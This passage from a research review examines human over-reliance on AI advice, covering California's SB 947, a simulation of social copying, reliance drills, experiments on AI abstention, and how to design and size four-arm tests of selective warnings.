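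California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", applies to decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

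The law doesn't cover hiring or promotion. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have covered both, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

SB 947 doesn't define "primarily", so employers have to judge when the duty to corroborate begins. They also have to design the review. A reviewer who looks for evidence to support a dismissal may find some and stop there. If she uses the same data as the system, she may repeat its mistakes, for instance when a faulty badge reader has recorded an employee as absent. A designer could make her assess the file before she sees the AI's recommendation, which would be a cognitive forcing function and goes further than the duty to corroborate.

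### A simulation of over-reliance in groups

People at work also see how their colleagues use AI, and may copy them. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates how this copying could spread over-reliance, but contains no field data.

The model has 400 simulated agents in a network, each facing 100 tasks in turn. An agent can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check the answer. Agents differ in their ability to solve tasks and to spot mistakes, and they learn from experience how good the AI is. The model assumes that they discover an answer's true quality only by checking it, and that unchecked answers tend to look better than they are. Checking takes effort, especially on hard tasks.

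An agent gives each option a score, roughly its expected quality minus its cost, and usually picks the option with the highest score. To represent social pressure, the model adds this amount to the score for accepting an answer unchecked:

s × (share of neighbours who accepted an unchecked answer on the previous task)

The number s determines how strongly agents follow their neighbours. With a poor AI and hard tasks, agents checked the AI's answer on 29% of tasks when s was 0, but on only 4% when s was 0.3. Biswas used the 0.3 case as the baseline for three interventions.

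| | Tasks on which agents checked | Over-reliance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Checking also visible to neighbours | 100% | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Social pressure reduced by 40% | 17% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Cost of checking reduced by 75% | 12% | – | 0.24 |

The over-reliance score is an average over all tasks. A wrong answer that an agent accepts unchecked counts as 1, and a partly correct answer accepted unchecked counts as 0.5. Regret is how far the agents' choices fell short of the best available ones, taking costs into account.

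Visible checking worked because it created social pressure to check, raising the score for checking whenever neighbours had checked. Biswas argues that making checking easier did little alone because agents were still influenced by their neighbours' unchecked use.

The comparison is uneven, however, because visible checking could add up to 1 to the score for checking, whereas the lower cost added only about 0.11 on a typical hard task. Even a cost of zero would have added only 0.15. Biswas found that weaker versions of the visibility measure led to only partial recovery. The slight rise in regret at the lower cost is also misleading. Part of it probably occurred because checking had become a better option, so agents who ignored it missed out on more. In a separate analysis in the paper, the cost of checking was the most influential factor in over-reliance when the AI was poor and tasks were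 hard.

The agents also see whether their neighbours really checked. In an office, colleagues might see only a ticked box in a shared document, and people could learn to tick it without checking. A record of who opened which sources would be harder to fake but would require more monitoring. Biswas presents the results as hypotheses for field experiments, and a firm could test this one by making such records visible in only some teams.

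### Reliance drills

To find out whether its rules work, an organisation needs to know how often staff accept wrong answers. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose planting mistakes in AI output to see whether staff catch them. They compare these drills to phishing simulations, in which companies send their employees fake scam emails.

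In one example from Hunter and colleagues, doctors use an AI to draft emails to patients. The AI would deliberately include a small but medically important mistake in about one draft in a thousand. If a doctor tried to send the email, the software would stop it and show her what she had missed. The organisation would assess the risks beforehand and look for unintended harm afterwards. A doctor who kept missing mistakes might have to take a training course. Doctors could suspend the drills when they had urgent emails to send. In settings as dangerous as nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

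Drills could help when an AI's natural mistakes are too rare to show a user's habits, but they would also be rare for any one person. A doctor who sends 20 such emails a day on 220 days a year would face about four drills a year. Even if she catches 80% of planted mistakes, she has a 59% chance of missing at least one of the four. Two hundred such doctors would face about 880 drills a year, enough for a good estimate of how often the group misses mistakes. Drills therefore seem better suited to judging an organisation's rules than its individual employees.

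Missing an AI's mistake is not always over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following the AI on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. The drill doesn't record what the doctor would have written without the AI, so she may not have known the right answer herself.

Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. They do not report having tried a drill in any organisation. Anthropic's test of whether paid testers would refuse a dangerous command in Claude Code resembled a drill, but it did not measure whether the experience made them more careful later.

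Drills could also backfire. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked, reject good advice or switch to chatbots that the organisation doesn't monitor. They recommend explaining the purpose to staff after each drill.

### Rules for the setting or for the individual

Rules based on the setting are more predictable than rules based on a person's skill or trust. Employees can read setting-based rules in advance and object to them. An auditor can check whether two people confirmed a biometric match, but would struggle to verify that a user's trust was 9 out of 10. People in the same role also get the same treatment, so nobody faces extra friction because a short test misjudged them.

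Such rules also need less personal data, which may matter legally. The National Law Review reports that from 1 January 2027 another California law, AB 1883, will prohibit employers from using AI-powered surveillance tools to infer a person's emotional state. Trust in an AI is an attitude, so the ban may not cover inferring it, but it would probably cover a system that detects stress or boredom from someone's typing. SB 947 could also apply if an employer used an over-reliance score to discipline staff, because its definition of an automated decision system includes software that produces scores.

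The main disadvantage of rules based on the setting is that they are coarse. The law firm's ban applies equally to a specialist who would spot the model's mistakes and a trainee who would miss them. It also treats all research as low-risk, although a wrong memo could misdirect a case for months.

There is also little experimental evidence for organisational rules. The experiments on skill and trust were mostly small and artificial, but they compared people's decisions under different rules. The case for organisational rules rests mainly on proposals, legal duties and Biswas's simulation, none of which shows that the rules make staff accept wrong advice less often. Until someone tests them, the best reasons to use these rules are practical, such as accountability and ease of enforcement.

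An organisation can also combine the two approaches. The law firm could have a rule that singles out client letters for extra checking, then use the model's uncertainty or the author's experience with the topic to choose which letters need a second reader. Everyone would know that client letters might be checked, and the firm would not need a second lawyer to read every one.

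## Testing a selective intervention and finding its side effects

The easiest way to test a targeting rule is to simulate it. Researchers collect people's unaided answers to a set of cases, along with the AI's answers. For each case on which the rule would make the AI abstain, they count the person's unaided answer as the final one. They can test any number of rules on the same records. But the method assumes that people who know the AI has abstained will decide exactly as they would without an AI.

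### What clinicians did when the AI abstained

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians from nine US states to decide how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using descriptions based on real hospital records. The three common causes of the condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these, and each has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians had to make three separate decisions for each patient.

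The adviser combined a neural network that analysed chest X-rays with a simpler model that used clinical data, and it gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100. It was not an LLM. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw all the scores. The other 134 saw a version that replaced some scores with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Before starting, this group had to confirm that the message did not mean the AI had ruled the condition out.

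The rule for abstaining used the known diagnoses, which no real system would have. This let the researchers study how people react to abstention separately from how well a rule finds mistakes. Of the 135 scores for the 45 patients, the rule withheld 28, including a few correct ones for realism. According to the main text, it withheld every wrong score, but the average accuracy of the remaining scores is listed as 91% in the appendix, so the rule apparently missed some wrong scores.

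The table covers only decisions where the rule withheld advice. Missed treatments are the share of needed treatments that patients did not get, and unneeded treatments are the share of cases without the condition in which clinicians treated it anyway.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
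| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

A simulation would have predicted that withholding the advice would raise the accuracy of treatment from 50% to 62%. Accuracy actually rose to only 55%, but the difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. The paper does not report a direct test of 55% against 50%.

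When the AI wrongly gave a high score, withholding it brought unneeded treatments back to about the unaided rate. But withholding a wrongly low score made almost no difference. Clinicians' rate of missed treatments was then 42%, about the same as when they saw the score and significantly higher than the unaided rate of 31%. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken an abstention as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the causes with a visible score may have come to mind more easily.

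They also note that in this condition, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would not see that problem.

The evidence for extra missed treatments is weaker than the headline result suggests. The preregistered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which returned almost to the unaided level when the AI abstained. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The unaided cases also always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. Missed treatments fell slightly on decisions where the AI still gave advice, which suggests that clinicians were not simply treating less as the survey went on, but the advice may have offset any such tendency.

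On decisions where the advice remained visible, accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% with all the scores and 83% with selective abstention. These results show no sign that abstaining on some conditions made clinicians ignore good advice on others. Weighting the results by the number of scores in each set gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with all the scores and 77% with abstention. Abstention did best, but it relied on a nearly perfect rule for when to abstain.

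Clinicians' reaction to abstention also seemed to depend on their experience with decision-support tools. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in their practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the AI abstained. Among the 78 who had, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%, and accuracy returned fully to its unaided level of 61%. The researchers did not test these differences for significance because the study was too small. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so that experience may not be the reason.

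### Telling people that the AI has abstained

An earlier experiment found that an abstention message could improve decisions. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The advice came from an image classifier that had been too uncertain to classify any of the 80 photographs. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier's best guess was right half the time.

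Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's guess, and 20 with both. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they learned only that the AI had deferred, a significant improvement. Bondi and colleagues think the message may have warned people that the photograph was difficult, so they concentrated harder. The researchers did not record how long people looked at each photograph, which would have helped to check this.

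Showing people the system's guess did more harm than good. By itself, seeing a correct guess raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points. People already agreed with most of the correct guesses before seeing them, so those guesses could change fewer minds than the wrong ones. A system that abstains but still shows its best guess may therefore lose much of the benefit of abstaining.

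The two experiments conflict less directly than they seem to. Bondi and colleagues compared photographs with and without a message, in a session where everyone knew an AI was involved. Jabbour and colleagues compared an AI that abstains with no AI at all. Their clinicians also saw the message next to scores for other conditions, whereas the wildlife task asked only one question per photograph. The clinicians rated patients as slightly more difficult when the AI abstained, but this apparently did not make them more accurate.

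Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other data, tasks or levels of expertise. Any test should therefore cover the wording and placement of the abstention message. A simulation would also make abstention look much better than it is if it used people's average accuracy instead of their accuracy on the withheld cases. In the wildlife study, volunteers who labelled the wider collection were individually right about 96% of the time, far more often than participants were on the photographs the AI found hard.

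### How abstention affects later advice

An AI that sometimes abstains can also change how people respond when it does give advice. Wolczynski and colleagues examined this for personal finance decisions in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They recruited 600 people online and analysed responses from 455, after excluding those who failed checks for attention, comprehension or automated responses.

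Participants made eight decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 or which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, read a message from the AI and made a final choice. The researchers had prepared the messages with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an LLM from Anthropic, and every message supported a good option.

One group received advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to be valuable, but the system actually withheld advice on two decisions chosen at random from the third through sixth. Because the choice was random, the result did not depend on the quality of a particular targeting rule. On the last two decisions, both groups always received a recommendation that differed from their first choice, and the researchers measured how often people switched to it.

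They classed 115 people as experts because their self-rated financial skill was in roughly the top 30%. The last row of the table is calculated from the group sizes.

| Acceptance on the last two decisions | Advice every time | AI sometimes abstained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Others (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |
| Everyone (455) | 64.3% | 64.4% | +0.1 points |

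Someone who looked only at the overall result would conclude that abstention made no difference. To establish that it affected the two groups differently, the researchers used an interaction test. It does not test each group separately. Instead, it tests whether the gap between the two changes, here 15.1 − (−5.3) = 20.4 points, is larger than chance would readily explain. They used a logistic regression of this form:

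log-odds of acceptance = b₀ + b₁ × abstention + b₂ × expert + b₃ × abstention × expert

"Abstention" and "expert" are each 1 or 0, so b₃ applies only to experts whose AI sometimes abstained. If abstention had the same effect on the odds for experts and non-experts, b₃ would be zero. b₃ was positive and significant (p = 0.016 after adjusting for factors such as confidence and response time). The fall among non-experts was not significant by itself, so the evidence that abstention discourages them is weak.

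The result also depends on how high people must rate themselves to count as experts. The interaction was still positive but no longer significant with two lower cut-offs. It was significant when the researchers used the whole scale instead of a cut-off. People's accuracy did not predict how they reacted to abstention, so a designer could not replace the self-rating with a quiz.

#### The role of mental burden

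Wolczynski and colleagues propose that confident people tire of comparing the AI's advice with their own judgement. After the experiment, participants rated how demanding it had been to understand the AI, decide when to rely on it and pick out the important information. Self-rated experts averaged 2.64 out of 5 when the AI always gave advice and 2.14 when it sometimes abstained. The other participants averaged 2.81 in both conditions.

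The pattern over time fits this explanation. When their first choice was wrong, experts who received constant advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later. Among experts whose AI abstained, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. Abstention may therefore have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it increased acceptance, though these figures come from only 182 decisions.

Burden seems to explain only a small part of the effect. The researchers multiplied abstention's estimated effect on burden by burden's estimated effect on acceptance, and found that this route accounted for about 2.3 points of the roughly 15-point rise in experts' acceptance. Participants also rated burden after making all their decisions, so rejecting the advice may have made it seem more burdensome.

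The group with constant advice also disagreed with the AI more often, about three times on average in the first six decisions, compared with once in the other group. On two decisions, the AI recommended the other good option even if the participant had already chosen well. Within the constant-advice group, experts who met more disagreement did not accept less advice later, but there were only 55 of them. An experiment that kept the amount of disagreement equal would better separate the effect of constant advice from the effect of disagreement.

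#### Why more acceptance does not mean less over-reliance

The experiment measures receptivity, which is how willing people are to take advice. It cannot show any change in over-reliance, because the AI never gave wrong advice. Self-rated experts could accept more good advice because they had become better at recognising it or because they had become less critical. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing how they react to bad advice.

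Accepting the AI's advice often did not improve the decision either. Participants' first choice was already good in 62% of the final decisions, so switching in those cases only replaced one good option with another. Self-rated experts made more good final choices when the AI sometimes abstained (87% against 78%), but they had started with better first choices (71% against 65%). An interaction test that adjusted for this difference was significant, but it was exploratory. Participants who did not rate themselves as experts made fewer good final choices when the AI sometimes abstained (85% against 90%).

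Abstaining at random also led to fewer good decisions right away. In the third to sixth decisions, 83% of final choices were good in the abstention group, compared with 91% in the group that always had advice. The abstention group spent 23 seconds on the second stage of each decision, compared with 43 seconds for the other group, partly because it had less to read. Abstaining would therefore have looked successful if only time had been measured.

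In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 participants each judge 18 responses from a system that never, occasionally or often refused to answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the responses. Participants did not rate the answers as more accurate when the system refused some questions, so occasional refusals did not seem to make the remaining answers more credible. However, the researchers measured participants' opinions, not their decisions.

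Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A company that chose between two versions of a chatbot by satisfaction scores could therefore choose the one that gives false answers instead of refusing.

### A test with four arms

A fair test of a selective intervention needs four randomly assigned groups. The first gets no intervention, the second gets the intervention on every answer, and the third gets it only on answers the targeting rule selects. The fourth gets as many interventions as the third, but at random moments.

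| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| General against none | The effect of the intervention when it accompanies every answer |
| Selective against none | The effect of the rule and the intervention together |
| Random against none | The effect of occasional interventions, wherever they fall |
| Selective against general | The effect of intervening less often and in chosen places |
| Selective against random | The effect of the rule's choice of moments |

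Researchers leave out the random arm more often than any other. Without it, a selective warning may seem well targeted when it helps only because it is rare. Noti and Chen's study of risk estimates had a random arm, but the clinical experiment did not. If the AI had sometimes withheld scores at random, including many correct ones, the researchers could have checked whether clinicians treated less after any abstention or only on the difficult decisions the rule selected.

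When the intervention is abstention, the general arm is a group that gets no AI advice. The experiment on financial advice had the no-intervention and random arms but no targeting rule, so it could not test whether abstaining at the right moments works better.

Matching the number of interventions between the selective and random arms is easy if the rule depends only on the AI's answers, because the experimenter can run it in advance. If the rule depends on the user's behaviour, the number will vary from person to person. The experimenter can then pair each person in the random arm with someone who has finished the selective arm, and give them as many interventions as their partner received, but at random moments.

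Participants in every arm can get the same neutral instruction, such as "the system sometimes shows a warning." Telling participants in the random arm that warnings mark doubtful answers would be false, and telling only those in the selective arm would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the rule. If the real product will explain its rule, the designer can add a fifth arm with that explanation.

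Assigning each participant to one arm is also better than varying the intervention from answer to answer. A warning on one answer may change how a participant reads the next, so their responses to unwarned answers may not show how they would respond without any warnings. The wildlife study has this weakness, because every participant saw all four kinds of message. In a workplace where colleagues copy one another, the experimenter may have to assign whole teams to the same arm.

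### What to measure

The test should record over-reliance, under-reliance, final accuracy and time. The earlier worked example, in which the AI is wrong in 150 of 1,000 conflict cases, shows why one measure is not enough. If the selective arm uses the better detector and people react to a warning the same way in every arm, the results are as follows.

| | Warnings | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct final answers |
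|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 60% | 25% | 698 |
| General | 1,000 | 40% | 35% | 643 |
| Selective | 175 | 48% | 26% | 707 |
| Random | 175 | 57% | 27% | 688 |

The general warning produces the least over-reliance but also the fewest correct answers. Random warnings reduce over-reliance slightly but lower accuracy, so the benefit of the selective warning comes entirely from when it appears.

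The two-stage method adds its own friction because people must answer before they see the advice. Researchers could instead show the advice immediately and compare how often people in each arm agree with wrong advice. With random assignment, about the same share of people in each arm would have made the same mistake alone, so a difference between the arms still reflects the intervention. A study could also assign some participants to each method to check whether answering first changes the result.

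Review time is easy to log. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions from LLMs, measured how long participants reviewed each response and recorded whether they would use it unchanged. But longer review helps only if people find more mistakes, so review time has to be compared with accuracy.

#### Untouched cases

Side effects may appear on answers that received no intervention. In the friction study by Collins and colleagues, for example, people consulted the model less even on biology, where nobody faced friction. People can also rely more on answers without a warning if they take its absence as a sign of safety. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a paper about a tool that highlights fallacies in online text, calls this the "implied truth effect", and one of its participants worried that readers would assume the unhighlighted parts were fine.

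To detect either effect, the experimenter should compare the cases that received no intervention in the selective arm with the same cases in the control arm, separately for right and wrong advice. If the rule for intervening depends on the user, the software can run it invisibly in the control arm and log when it would have intervened. But an intervention can change the behaviour that the rule monitors, so the rule may select different moments in the two arms. The experimenter can avoid this problem by using a fixed set of questions that never receive an intervention in any arm.

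Small spillovers can matter more than the direct effect. In the example, 825 conflict cases get no warning, and the AI is right in 765 of them. If warnings on other cases make people more suspicious in general, and acceptance on these 825 cases falls by one percentage point, people lose about 7 correct answers, which is more than the detector's net benefit of 6 once interruptions are counted.

An implied truth effect could improve accuracy in the same example. If acceptance of unwarned advice rose by five percentage points, people would accept 3 more wrong answers and 38 more right ones. Over-reliance on the unwarned mistakes would still increase, which could matter a great deal if a few of them were dangerous.

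#### Choosing the wrong answers

A test goes faster if the AI is wrong more often than it is in real use. In *Is That Clear?*, 360 of the 540 responses contained a deliberate violation of the user's requirements. But people who see many mistakes may become more suspicious than real users are. The experimenter also has to weight the results for right and wrong advice by the real error rate to estimate how the product will affect accuracy.

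Planted mistakes are a poor test of a rule that uses the model's confidence. If a researcher changes a correct date to a false one, the model's confidence still refers to the original date, so the error does nothing to trigger the rule. Researchers can test such a rule better by collecting many of the model's own answers and oversampling the wrong ones.

### How many decisions a test needs

Most decisions in a realistic test provide no information about over-reliance, because the advice is right. Suppose an intervention is expected to reduce over-reliance from p₁ = 40% to p₂ = 30%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test. The number of independent conflict cases with wrong advice needed in each arm is then

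n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p is the average of the two rates, 35%. The answer is about 356. If only 15% of all decisions are such cases, each arm needs about 2,370 decisions.

These figures assume that every case comes from a different person. Several decisions by one person tell the experimenter less than the same number from different people, because someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept another. The required number of cases has to be multiplied by

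1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of relevant cases per person and r measures how similar one person's decisions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If each person contributes six cases and r is 0.2, the multiplier is 2. Each arm then needs 712 cases from 119 people, who make 40 decisions each. Doubling the length of the session would reduce this only to 95 people, and they might be tired by the end.

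Comparing selective warnings with random ones usually takes more data than comparing them with no warnings, because random warnings also catch some mistakes. In the worked example, detecting the drop from 60% over-reliance without warnings to 48% with selective ones takes about 270 independent cases per arm. Detecting the difference between random and selective warnings takes about 540.

Comparing subgroups requires even more participants. If half of the participants are novices and half are experts, detecting that an intervention works 10 points better for novices takes about four times as many people as detecting a 10-point effect overall. Jabbour and colleagues planned for about 250 clinicians to detect a 10-point change in diagnostic accuracy across the whole sample, which helps explain why they could not test for differences by experience.

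The designer should therefore choose a few subgroups before collecting data, because testing twenty and reporting the one with a significant result would prove little. Self-rated expertise and previous AI use are reasonable choices given the two abstention experiments. The designer should report the effect and its margin of error for each subgroup, and use an interaction test to compare them.

Final accuracy is the hardest outcome to test. In the worked example, selective warnings raise it by about one percentage point in conflict cases, and reliably detecting a change that small would take about 36,000 conflict cases per arm. A laboratory experiment that finds no change in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. The designer can get a more precise estimate by measuring how the intervention affects acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, then combining the results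 with the AI's known error rate.

Developers of a product with many users could run the same four arms during a gradual release and have experts mark a random sample of answers afterwards. Such a trial could reveal a one-point spillover that would be too small to detect in a laboratory study. It could also run for months, long enough to show whether people stop noticing the warnings.
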